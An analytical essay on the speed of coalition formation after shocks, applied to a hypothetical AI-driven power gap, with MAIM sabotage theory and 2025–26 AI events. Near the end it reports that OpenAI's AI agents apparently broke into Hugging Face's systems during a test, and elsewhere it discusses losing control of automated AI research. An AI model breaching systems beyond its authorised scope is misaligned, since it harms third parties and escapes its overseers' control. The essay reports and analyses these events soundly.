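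Rwanda is strong evidence that a sudden, terrible event isn't enough to produce a timely coalition. It is weaker evidence about shocks like the invasions of Kuwait and Ukraine, because in Rwanda no state had invaded another and governments at first disagreed, or claimed to disagree, about what was happening. The 2008 war in Georgia is closer to those cases, but it led only to a few postponed meetings and some unarmed monitors.

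### What larger samples add

A few cases can refute a universal claim, but they can't show how much any one factor usually matters. Statistical studies are better suited to estimating that, although most measure who joins coalitions or how long crises last, not how quickly coalitions form.

In her 2017 article *The Politics of Diplomacy*, Henke tested whether countries with more diplomatic ties to the United States were more likely to join its coalitions. She counted every bilateral treaty a country had concluded with the United States since 1945 and every international organisation both belonged to. For her main dataset, she treated every country with armed forces as a possible member of each of 41 US-led coalitions from 1990 to 2005, which gave 4,966 observations.

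The number of ties predicted participation well. With other factors held at their averages, the results were:

| Ties with the United States | Chance of joining at all | Chance of sending at least 100 troops |
|---|---|---|
| 71 (the average) | 15% | 3% |
| 129 (one standard deviation above) | 25% | 6% |
| 188 (two standard deviations above) | 37% | 11% |

Henke's model is a logistic regression, so its coefficients describe changes in the odds of joining. The coefficient for each additional treaty tie was 0.010. One more tie therefore has a very small effect, multiplying the odds by about 1.01, but 58 more ties multiply them by about 1.8.

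Once Henke accounted for diplomatic ties, formal American allies were somewhat less likely than other countries to join, and when she excluded UN operations, alliances made no clear difference. She argues that American officials learn what each government wants through embassies, treaties and summits, which helps them design an offer, while through an alliance they learn mostly about that government's military concerns.

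Henke also reran a study by the political scientist David Lake of 15 US-led coalitions between 1950 and 2000. Lake had found that countries more dependent on American military protection were more likely to take part. When Henke added diplomatic ties to his model, the effect of dependence was no longer statistically significant. Dependence did seem to explain the Japanese and German contributions to the Gulf War, but those were mainly money, and Henke and Lake counted troops.

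A country with many treaties may resemble the United States in ways that no dataset records, which could explain Henke's result, although the result survived a test designed to remove fixed differences of this kind. Diplomatic ties and alliances also overlap (the correlation is 0.6), so their effects are harder to separate. Of the 41 coalitions, 36 operated under an international organisation such as the UN or NATO, so many were closer to peacekeeping missions than to the emergency coalition of 1990. But diplomatic ties take decades to accumulate, so if Henke is right, part of what looks like quick recruitment depends on work that diplomats did long before the crisis.

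Chiba and Johnson come closer to measuring time, estimating that a coalition lengthens a crisis by 284 days (95 percent confidence interval 163 to 488 days). This is the difference between a predicted 296 days with a coalition and 12 days without one. The 12-day figure is hard to believe, since crises without a coalition lasted 120 days on average. A simpler model that doesn't correct for which crises attract coalitions predicted 384 days with one and 128 without, a difference of 256. The two models therefore give fairly similar estimates of the added time, but not of the percentage increase.

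The correction is more relevant to speed because it implies that coalitions tend to form in crises that would otherwise have ended sooner, perhaps because partners prefer problems that look solvable. The reluctance over Rwanda fits that pattern. Chiba and Johnson also found that a coalition was more likely when an international organisation became involved and when the disputants had more neighbours. They found no clear evidence that a gap in military strength between the two sides made a coalition more likely, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

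Shocks might also speed up changes in lasting military ties. In *Shifting sands*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden changes between 1990 and 2010 in the network of defence cooperation agreements, which govern routine military contacts. They linked two countries in a given year if the pair had signed an agreement in that year or the previous four. They then used an algorithm to sort the countries into groups with many ties within each group and few between groups, and a second procedure to identify the years when this structure changed.

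The pattern of military ties changed in 1994, 1999 and 2006. NATO fought over Kosovo in 1999, but none of the three years matches the invasion of Kuwait, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the invasion of Iraq or the war in Georgia. Military ties therefore seem to change more slowly than the news, but this is only weak evidence against an effect of shocks, because the five-year window would blur a sudden burst of signings and the data end before Russia seized Crimea.

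### Coalitions set up at short notice

A 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil, a network of research institutes advising the G20 group of large economies, defines ad hoc coalitions as autonomous arrangements that states set up for a specific task "at short notice for a limited time frame". The number of these coalitions has been roughly level since the late 2000s, but more countries take part in them. The UN has become less active over the same period, and when the brief was published it had sent out no new large peacekeeping missions since 2014.

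According to the brief, such coalitions are quick to set up because they avoid the deadlock of large organisations, concentrate on one task, suit the interests of the states involved and leave each government in control of its own forces. In *Is liberal internationalism worth saving?*, Karlsrud, Hofmann and Reykers agree that these coalitions are fast but describe their longer-term record as patchy. They also point out that the coalitions face weaker checks on their spending and treatment of civilians.

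These reasons are plausible, and none of them involves a shock. But short notice is part of the definition of an ad hoc coalition, so researchers who study only coalitions that meet the definition can't discover that ad hoc coalitions are quick. They would need to compare these coalitions with attempts that dragged on or failed, which the definition may exclude.

Some of the examples in the brief weren't especially fast. Nigeria and its neighbours have run a joint force against the Islamist group Boko Haram since 2015, but its insurgency was already about six years old by then. In Haiti, gangs had been gaining ground for years, so governments had no obvious day on which to start. The Security Council authorised a Kenyan-led mission there in October 2023, and the first Kenyan police landed the following June. That delay of more than eight months came after governments had decided to act, so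 a sharper shock might have done little to shorten it.

### Which explanation fits which stage

The best evidence for the effect of a shock comes from cases where preparation stayed about the same while the threat changed. Western officials had discussed cutting Russian banks off from Swift all winter, and agreed to a partial ban within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland and Sweden had built nearly all their ties with NATO by 2014 but applied for membership only in 2022. In both cases, the shock seems to have sped up the political decision. It helped most where acting cost little or seemed safe. The EU still took more than three months after the invasion to ban most Russian oil, and Germany and the United States took eleven months to approve sending tanks.

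Preparation explains more of what happened after the decision. Poland delivered its first Leopard tanks 30 days after Germany approved them, because it already had the tanks in service. The F-16s took 443 days because pilots, mechanics and airfields weren't ready. NATO completed its accession talks with each Nordic applicant in a day, after working with both for 28 years. The main exception is the reserve freeze, which officials drafted and carried out within four days, but few measures are as simple.

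Preparation can also help leaders decide a little faster by giving them something definite to approve, as the EU's draft sanctions did in July 2014. But those drafts had existed for months before leaders used them, so they can't explain why leaders acted when they did.

The case that leadership is necessary is about as strong as the case that shock is. Nearly every fast case in the table had a leader, including the PSI, which did not follow an attack. Georgia and Rwanda had no pivotal state, and little happened until France decided to act in Rwanda. But the warning about choosing cases applies here too, and leadership partly depends on shock, because a state often leads only once an event has made it care. In Iraq in 2003, the United States led with great determination but without a shock, and gained a narrow coalition for the invasion and a longer list of small contributors afterwards.

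Finland and Sweden don't fit this account well. They were asking to join an existing alliance, so they needed no pivotal state to recruit them. A standing alliance may do some of a leader's work, while also giving vetoes to states that a leader could have left out.

Money mostly helped to widen coalitions and remove vetoes, and it seldom sped anything up. In a 1965 memo that Henke found, John McNaughton, a US assistant secretary of defense, considered what it would take to get other countries to send troops to the Vietnam War, which had escalated by stages. He noted that Australia could send more troops without payment, and he thought Greece, Taiwan, the Philippines and Thailand might send some for $300 million to $500 million. Winning over a third group, including Britain and West Germany, would mean "selling our souls and raising hob in various ways". Thailand and the Philippines did send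 troops, but Britain and West Germany never sent any to fight.

Even after an invasion, incentives can fail to bring countries into a coalition. In the first months of the Korean War, the United States supported Brazil's re-election to the Security Council, released $25 million for the Brazilian steel industry and proposed talks on more aid. Uruguay's president considered sending 2,000 soldiers and wanted American arms in return. Neither country joined. Ethiopia, which also bargained hard for weapons, sent nearly 1,300 soldiers. Each of these negotiations took months, so a coalition that depends on incentives will probably form slowly unless its core members are willing to start without the rest, as they were in 1990.

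The evidence therefore best supports the claim that a shock shortens only some stages. A large shock can bring forward a declaration and make governments accept burdens they had refused. It does much less to shorten training, production or a dispute with a government that holds a veto.

### What makes a shock effective

Four features seem to separate the shocks that produced quick action from those that didn't: the event happened on a known date, governments could tell who was responsible, the public could see victims, and somebody had named a remedy. This pattern comes from six events, so it is only a hypothesis.

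| Event | Datable event | Clear author | Visible victims | Stated remedy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1990 | yes | yes | yes | Iraqi withdrawal | Sanctions in 4 days |
| Rwanda, 1994 | yes | disputed at first | yes, very many | disputed | Troops after about 110 days |
| Georgia, 2008 | yes | disputed | yes | ceasefire | No sanctions |
| Crimea, 2014 | yes | Russia denied it | very few | unclear | Economic sanctions after 154 days |
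| Flight MH17, 2014 | yes | Russia denied it | yes | draft sanctions | Economic sanctions agreed in 12 days |
| Ukraine, 2022 | yes | yes | yes | sanctions planned in advance | Sanctions within days |

All six events in the table happened on a specific date, so the table can't show how coalitions respond to gradual change. When a situation worsens a little every week, governments don't have to decide in any particular week. This was the case in Haiti, and in eastern Ukraine during the months of growing Russian involvement before MH17.

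Clear responsibility for a shock matters because governments need to know whom to sanction or fight. Iraq openly annexed Kuwait in 1990, and American officials had spent months publicising Russia's plans before the 2022 invasion. Russia's denial over Crimea, and the argument over who had started the war in Georgia, gave reluctant governments a reason to wait. MH17 is a partial exception. Russia denied any part in it, but European governments had blamed Russia for the wider conflict since March 2014, so they didn't need to settle every fact about the missile before acting.

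The number of victims seems to matter less than who they are. Far more people died in Rwanda than in the other five events, and the response was among the slowest. Most of the dead on MH17 were Dutch, and the Dutch government had a vote on EU sanctions. But the effect isn't predictable even when a country loses its own citizens. The deaths of ten Belgian soldiers led Belgium to pull out of Rwanda, because withdrawing could protect the rest.

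A stated remedy gives governments something to agree to. In its first resolution on Kuwait, the Security Council told Iraq where its troops had to return, and later resolutions could refer back to that demand. In Rwanda, Council members at first couldn't agree whether UN troops should protect civilians, stay out of the civil war or leave. The remedy is also the only one of these features that officials can prepare before a shock, as they did in the winter of 2021–22. But naming a remedy may not help much if it is expensive. In February 2022, for example, governments already knew that a full energy embargo would hurt Russia most.

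Even a shock with all four features doesn't affect every government alike. India and Finland both saw the invasion of Ukraine, but India stayed out of the sanctions, so what each government concluded about its own safety probably mattered more than how visible the invasion was.

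## Whether an AI-driven power gap would produce such a shock

An AI-driven power gap might not produce a sudden shock the way an invasion does. If one country gained much more from AI than the rest, its economy and armed forces could outgrow theirs over several years without any single event that other governments had to respond to. Nobody has yet seen a gap of this size, so any view on whether states would combine against the leader has to rest on theory and the earlier cases.

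### How AI could widen the gap

The usual argument begins with AI research. Companies already use AI to help develop AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, considers what would happen if AI systems did this work without people. It calls this an "intelligence recursion". Each generation of systems would design a better one, so a lead of a few months could grow much longer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this to end in superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

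AI could also replace labour in the rest of the economy. Once AI systems can do most office and laboratory work, a country can add workers by adding chips, and its output depends less on its population. Military uses would probably follow. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a state with the only superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, for example with much better missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja think the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any single weapon.

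Critics doubt that the lead would grow so large. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose objections Hendrycks and Khoja summarise, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. The reply is that a small lead could still become decisive if the leader automated its research first. That may be right, but it assumes that research effort is the main limit on progress.

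Physical limits might slow the leader down. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect a country's AI capabilities to grow quickly at first and then level off as it runs short of electricity, water, chips or skilled people. Foreign suppliers could postpone the slowdown. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it gives a reason to expect a limit but can't show when a country would reach it.

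### What other governments could see

Outsiders could watch some of this happening, but the parts they could see are not always the important ones.

| Development | Fairly visible | Mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Data centres, chip purchases, models on public sale | Better algorithms, models that a company keeps for its own use |
| Automated labour | Company revenues, electricity use, growth figures | How much of the growth comes from AI |
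| Military use | Exercises, weapons tests, large purchases | Cyberweapons, software in existing weapons |

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why chips and data centres can be a misleading measure of AI progress. Progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data, which satellites cannot photograph. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected.

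The article describes two opposite mistakes American officials might make. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new model design and learn of a breakthrough too late. A country in the lead also has good reason to understate its progress, to avoid inviting sabotage.

Even with good information, a foreign government judging from a distance may not be able to tell how capable another country's AI models are or will become. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that developers themselves can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training.

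One intelligence agency's alarm is not enough to form a coalition. In the autumn of 2021 the United States had satellite images of Russian troops near Ukraine, but French and German officials still doubted that Russia would invade. Evidence about an algorithm would be harder to show to allies than satellite images, and easier to dispute. If the United States were the country pulling ahead, other governments would also lose the source of many of their best warnings.

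### A gap that grows by 0.04 percent a day

Suppose two economies start at the same size, then one grows 20 percent a year, far faster than any large economy grows today, while the other grows 3 percent. After one year the first is about 16.5 percent larger than the second (1.20 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.165), and after three years it is 58 percent larger. But the ratio between them rises by only about 0.04 percent a day, and statisticians routinely revise quarterly growth figures by more than that.

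Iraq overran Kuwait in about a day, so a government that had ignored the Iraqi build-up on 1 August 1990 could not ignore the occupation on 3 August. In the growth example, little changes from one day to the next, and a minister who wants to wait for next year's figures can always make a reasonable case. Each year of waiting makes a response harder, because the leading state can afford more weapons, more chips and more generous offers to other states.

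Governments might still react to a gap that grew slowly. A rise of 58 percent in three years is enormous by the standards of economic history, and governments plan their defence budgets over longer periods than that. They might spend more, build their own data centres and sign research agreements with each other. This would be the usual slow kind of balancing, and it might be too slow if the gap kept widening at the same rate.

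### Power without a declared intention

In Walt's theory, a state's power is one of four things that make it threatening. AI would raise the leading state's power almost by definition, and probably its offensive capability too. Some military uses of AI are mainly defensive, but even a missile shield can frighten other countries because it weakens their ability to retaliate.

Nearness is harder to judge, because distance offers less protection from a cyberattack than from an army. A country that leads in AI might therefore threaten countries that had never worried about its soldiers. Its intentions may not change, and they might be hard for other countries to infer from its data centres, since a government that wanted to cure diseases could build much the same ones as a government that wanted to dominate its neighbours.

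In 1950 the United States produced about three times as much as the Soviet Union, yet most other industrial powers took the American side. At the growth rates in the example, a threefold gap would open between two equal economies in about seven years. If Walt is right, such a gap should alarm countries that already distrust the leader much more than countries that don't.

Hendrycks and Khoja effectively disagree. They argue that earlier military inequalities were damaging but bearable, whereas a state with the only superintelligence could dominate its rivals completely. They write that American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. That is believable, but Russia distrusted such promises long before AI. It is much less obvious that Canada or Japan would react the same way.

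Their argument has a stronger version. If one state could disarm all the others, its present intentions would do little to protect them, because an election or a coup could bring in a leader with different ones. Even governments friendly to that state would then have reason to fear its power. But this version depends on a military advantage that nobody has demonstrated, and governments would probably want to see some sign of it before they broke with a protector.

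### Events that could turn the gap into a shock

A single event could make a gradual gap suddenly alarming. Five seem plausible, and they would affect other governments in different ways.

| Event | What other governments would learn | Why they might still hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| The leader demonstrates a new capability, such as blinding air defences in an exercise | How strong it has become | Nobody is hurt, and it may call the capability defensive |
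| Its government orders a major cyberattack | That it is willing to do serious harm | It can deny responsibility |
| It cuts off access to AI services or chips | How much they depend on its goodwill | It can exempt countries that cooperate |
| It makes a demand backed by new weapons | What it wants and how far it will go | Resistance may look hopeless |
| A rival sabotages its data centres | That the rival finds the gap intolerable | The rival may look like the aggressor |

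Demonstrating a secret weapon would be the clearest test of whether power alone alarms people, but a government has little reason to do it, because its rivals would learn what to defend against. A government would be most likely to take that risk if it wanted something from them, and the demonstration would then be part of a threat rather than a display of power alone.

A cyberattack would have victims and a clear date, but governments might not agree on who was responsible. Russia's denials over Crimea showed that such doubt can give governments that prefer to wait an excuse to do so. The leading AI power could give them another by claiming that its systems had acted without orders.

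A cut-off would be easier to attribute, since the supplier usually has to announce or at least admit it. Clancy and Naugle compare reliance on foreign AI to flying combat aircraft from another country's airfields, which the owner can close. If hospitals, banks and factories ran on the leader's models, the damage would appear within hours. The obvious remedy would be to restore access, but the leader could offer to do so country by country, giving each government a reason to make its own deal.

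In January 2025 the United States published a mild early version of such rules, a framework that put countries into tiers for access to advanced chips and models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says that some companies would have needed extensive security measures to run controlled American models in "tier 2" countries. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May, so other governments never had to decide how to respond to it in full operation.

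A threat backed by new weapons would be most like the invasion of Kuwait, because it would reveal the leader's intentions as well as its power. It would probably do more to unite other states than any of the other events, but it might come too late. Weapons good enough to make the threat convincing might also be good enough to defeat a coalition, and the states best placed to resist would be those that had prepared before there was a dramatic event to respond to.

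### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that powerful rivals would act before the gap became permanent. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because neither side would survive it. Unlike mutual assured destruction, MAIM relies on sabotaging a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating after an attack.

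On this argument, a state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others, and they could not rely on its promises. They would therefore see an attempt to get there first as a threat to their survival. They could disrupt it, because advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to put underground, chips from a fragile supply chain, and companies whose security is often poor. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, missile strikes and finally attacks on targets unconnected with AI. A leading state that expected this would hold back and might accept inspections.

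The theory resembles Benson and Smith's model of alliances, in which a state attacks early if it expects to lose a lot of power soon. Here the rival would act against one country's growth instead of an alliance.

MIRI's essay agrees that states are unlikely to sit idle but doubts that sabotage would stop a determined leader. Developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit. In the war games the essay's author had joined, which the author admits are a small sample, sabotage slowed both the American and Chinese projects but halted neither. If sabotage can only delay a project, rivals would have to threaten wider attacks to deter it, and that would carry a much greater risk of war.

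It would also be hard to say when sabotage was justified. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose fully automated AI research as a warning line. MIRI's essay argues that companies will automate the work gradually, so no step will clearly cross the line, and that the final stage could be over before rivals noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have that stage lasting months to years, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. The United States, for example, has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is.

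Wildeford doubts that threats of sabotage would work as a deterrent (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). Hendrycks and Khoja quote a particularly difficult objection from analysts at RAND, an American research organisation. A state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. The reply is that threats can still steer the leading state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. That seems reasonable, but it would only slow the leading state, which is a more modest aim than deterring it.

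Whatever its merits as deterrence, MAIM doesn't predict a coalition. Countries that can wreck a data centre by themselves have little need of partners, and the rest will be tempted to leave the job to them. If the sabotage became public, it would be a real shock, since it would happen on a specific date and might kill many people. But third countries might turn against the saboteur, especially if its intelligence had been wrong. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

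### Accidents that alarm everyone

A different kind of shock would come from an accident in which an AI system did great damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if the leader automated its research, even its allies would have good reason to worry, because people might lose control of the result. The leader would face the same danger as its allies.

The response would be different too. Governments worried about a rival's power want to limit what that rival can do, while governments worried about AI itself need common rules, which would achieve little if the leading country stayed out. An accident could even increase that country's influence, since its engineers would know most about what had gone wrong. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to new conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the victims, which the Soviet Union joined, but not to a coalition against Soviet power.

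The two kinds of shock could be hard to tell apart at first. If the leader's AI shut down a neighbour's power grid, the neighbour would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it. Other governments would probably judge it an attack or an accident depending on how much they trusted the leader. They would then disagree about what had happened before they could discuss what to do, as European governments did after the war in Georgia.

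### Why other states might accept the gap

The leader could try to reassure other governments. Petrie and colleagues propose fitting AI chips with a second processor, inside a tamper-proof case, that would check what the chip was doing. A state could then prove, for example, that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing how the model worked. The leader could also let its models run on such chips in another country, under terms that prevented the host from copying a model and the leader from switching it off. That would remove much of the host's fear of being cut off.

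The technology would have to withstand the world's best intelligence agencies, and no existing version can. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors could take apart or closely test about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them. Aarne and Petrie also propose several other checks, but a government that feared for its survival might want a higher chance of detection. The leading state would also have to agree to give up part of its advantage.

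Shared gains could also reassure rivals without such elaborate proof. Western Europe accepted American predominance after 1945 partly because it benefited from it. Suppose the leader in the growth example sells its AI cheaply to a rival, whose growth rises from 3 to 8 percent. The ratio between the two economies still rises by about 11 percent a year. But the rival's citizens are getting richer faster than they ever have, and few politicians would want to end that just because the gap is widening.

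Dependence may restrain governments even when they get less out of the arrangement. Japan's reliance on American protection probably helps explain why it helped pay for the Gulf War. A country that also relied on American models to run its hospitals and ministries would have more to lose from a quarrel. Clancy and Naugle expect governments to respond by building more of their own AI, but the costs are enormous, and most will need foreign chips to do it. Dependence therefore gives them a motive to balance but also makes it dangerous to start.

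### Who would recruit and pay

The United States organised most of the earlier coalitions, so it matters a great deal which country pulls ahead in AI. If China pulled ahead, the United States could recruit against it through its existing alliances in Asia and Europe. Other states would lack their usual organiser if the country pulling ahead were the United States.

China would have the strongest motive to replace the United States as coalition leader and could afford to do so. But Japan, India and Taiwan are much closer to China and fear it more, so many of the richest potential members would refuse to follow it. The EU has the money and fewer enemies, but any one of its governments can veto a foreign policy decision. Britain and Germany took over the Contact Group when Washington stepped back, which shows that others can lead, but the forum already existed and they were still working against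 Russia.

A few smaller countries would matter more than their size suggests. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block this supply chain for months or years. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could therefore considerably slow the growth of an American lead, though all four rely on the United States for their defence.

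The leading country could also reward states for staying out of a coalition against it, just as pivotal states reward others for joining one. If its economy grew 20 percent a year, it could offer better terms every year, including cheap access to its AI models. It might need to win over only one government to block any EU decision that required unanimity. Close diplomatic ties were associated with joining American-led coalitions in Henke's data, and they would presumably also make states slower to join a coalition against the United States.

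### The dispute over Greenland

In January 2026 the United States put direct pressure on several of its allies. The dispute was not about AI, but it gives some evidence of how such countries behave when the leading state threatens them.

*Trump opens a second front in Europe*, an account by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, starts on 4 January, when President Trump repeated in an interview that the United States needed Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. Two days later, Denmark and other European countries declared that NATO should deal with the island's security. A few allies then sent small numbers of troops for a Danish-led exercise called Arctic Endurance.

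On 17 January Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain (KIOS, *Trump says 8 EU countries to be charged 10% tariff*, 2026). It would start in February and rise to 25 percent in June unless they agreed to "the Complete and Total purchase of Greenland". The eight countries replied the next day with a joint statement that Dazio, Leicester and Cook (2026) called unusual and very strong. They promised "full solidarity" with Denmark and Greenland and warned of a "dangerous downward spiral", but threatened no retaliation (Norway's Office of the Prime Minister, *Statement by Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom*, 2026).

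So allies can publicly oppose the leading state within a day when it threatens them openly. The threat had a date and a known author, and the obvious remedy was to withdraw it. Most of the governments had also agreed on their position in the previous two weeks, so they needed little preparation to reply.

They agreed less on what to do next. The EU was considering tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, according to media reports cited by Rizospastis, the newspaper of the Greek Communist Party. France wanted to use the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law that would let it restrict American companies' access to public contracts and services markets. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called for a prudent and proportionate response. Italy had not sent troops and was not on Trump's tariff list, and its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, offered to mediate. Leaving some allies off the list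 gave them a reason to stay out of the dispute.

The military support was also slight. Airforce Technology's *Nato's highest military committee to meet amid Greenland crisis* described Europe's backing for Denmark as largely verbal. Denmark's commander in the Arctic said he did not expect an American attack, so there was no need for a larger force. The small force therefore isn't evidence of what the allies would have done against a real military threat.

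Trump cancelled the tariffs on 21 January, four days after announcing them. PBS News' *Trump cancels tariff threat over Greenland* (2026) reported that he and NATO's secretary general had agreed on the framework of a future deal. The allies' unity may have helped change his mind. But it was unclear whether American law allowed the tariffs, and he may have thought the framework was good enough. Because he cancelled them so soon, the Europeans never had to decide whether to retaliate.

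The final agreement took much longer. Trump signed it with the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers on 22 September, and Denmark's parliament ratified it on 19 November, 306 days after the tariff threat. The vote was unanimous (Jacobsen and Little, 2026, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*). According to Fakti's *Denmark ratifies agreement with the US on Greenland*, the agreement confirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to decide their own future. It also lets the United States expand its base at Pituffik, set up further defence zones if the other parties consent, and possibly build part of the Golden Dome missile defence system.

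Denmark kept the island and the United States got more military access to it, so the allies resisted the main demand but accommodated much of the rest. They also worked mainly through NATO, whose strongest member is the United States. Some Europeans have since cautiously called for more independence. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) recommends a larger European and Canadian effort in the Arctic, partly to strengthen confidence in solidarity with Denmark and partly to help protect the United States from Russia and China.

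## How governments have responded to AI surprises since January 2025

The AI events that most surprised governments in 2025 and 2026 came from companies, and no state used them to demand anything, whereas in the Greenland dispute a government threatened specific allies. The AI events are therefore weak tests of how states would react to a rival pulling far ahead, but they do provide some real dates to compare with the earlier cases.

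| Event | Day 0 | What became visible | Days to a joint declaration | Days to a joint binding commitment | Days to a joint working capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek releases R1 | 20 January 2025 | A cheap Chinese model close to the best American ones | none | none | none |
| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | A model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws | none | none | none |
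| Hugging Face discloses a break-in | 16 July 2026 | An attack that OpenAI later traced to its own AI agents | 71 (United States and China) | none | none confirmed by day 140 |

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Anyone could download R1, and it came close on tests of mathematics and programming to the best model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. On the seventh day after R1's release, Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call", and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment".

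The United States and Britain did respond together to the original Sputnik. The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 4 October 1957, which suggested that its rockets could soon reach North America. Twenty-one days later, President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, promised closer cooperation on nuclear weapons, and their governments signed a treaty on it 272 days after the launch. So a technical surprise that hurts nobody can speed up cooperation, at least between allies who already fear the country responsible.

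Nothing similar followed the release of R1. Governments acted separately, mostly over how the DeepSeek app handled people's data. Italy's privacy regulator moved to block the app 10 days after the release, and Australia banned it from government devices on day 15. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on day 26, after that country's regulator raised concerns. About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, signed a declaration on AI in Paris three weeks after the release, but France had been planning that summit since the previous year.

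The Sputnik comparison also fails because other countries could run R1 on their own computers for free, whereas they could not use the Soviet rocket. Many therefore had as much reason to welcome R1 as to fear it. R1 also showed that China was catching up with the United States, which is nearly the opposite of one country pulling away.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic, another American AI company, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from general release and gave access to a group of technology companies and other organisations, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model.

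Some officials responded within days. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large American banks the same week. By day 6 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published its own evaluation, in which the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network. Finance ministers discussed the model at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings that month but made no joint commitment.

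These officials already had staff and a clear responsibility for the problem. The British institute had been testing models since 2023, and bank supervisors constantly worry about cyberattacks. The repair work also had a head start because Anthropic had recruited its partners before the announcement. The export controls of 2022 were likewise prepared before they were made public.

Of the three events, Mythos Preview most resembles the AI-driven power gap, because a company in the leading country had a capability that others lacked. But several foreign governments and banks mainly wanted access to it. A government that hopes to use the model has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company and Washington, which makes joining a coalition against the United States less attractive.

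### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Four days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI concluded that its own agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had probably broken in during a test of their hacking ability.

Several public steps followed.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|
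| 12 | 28 July | The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appears |
| 53 | 7 September | China's foreign ministry confirms contacts with the United States about AI |
| 69 | 23 September | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic brief the UN Security Council |
| 71 | 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue and incident channel with China |
| 75 | 29 September | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |
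| 123 | 16 November | The United States tightens limits on China's access to advanced chips |
| 126 | 19 November | Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, meet in Shenzhen |
| 127 | 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with China |
| 134 | 27 November | Planned date of the next dialogue |

The breach probably had less influence than the order of these dates suggests. The letter came first, but it committed no government to anything. The Security Council had first met on AI in July 2023 and had discussed it again since, so the briefing continued an existing practice, though the breach must have given the speakers a vivid example.

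The White House accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court. AI companies had made comparable voluntary promises to the Biden administration in 2023. By the time of the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down deliberately, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had quickly backed him, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Amodei and Altman have since said that their companies slowed internal development, which Altman said was a real competitive disadvantage. The companies may therefore have given up more after the summer than any government did.

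### The dialogue between the United States and China

The wider talks had origins other than the breach, although the incident channel seems at first to be the clearest response to it, because the channel is meant for that kind of event. Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May, and American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva as early as May 2024. By 7 September the press was reporting that a new dialogue might take place within weeks. Asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the two sides were in communication, according to *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (邵 and 冯, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

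Relations were fairly cool at the time. In his essay, Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, described the Chinese commerce ministry's angry reply. Beijing could see a proposal to slow AI down for everyone's safety as an attempt to keep China behind.

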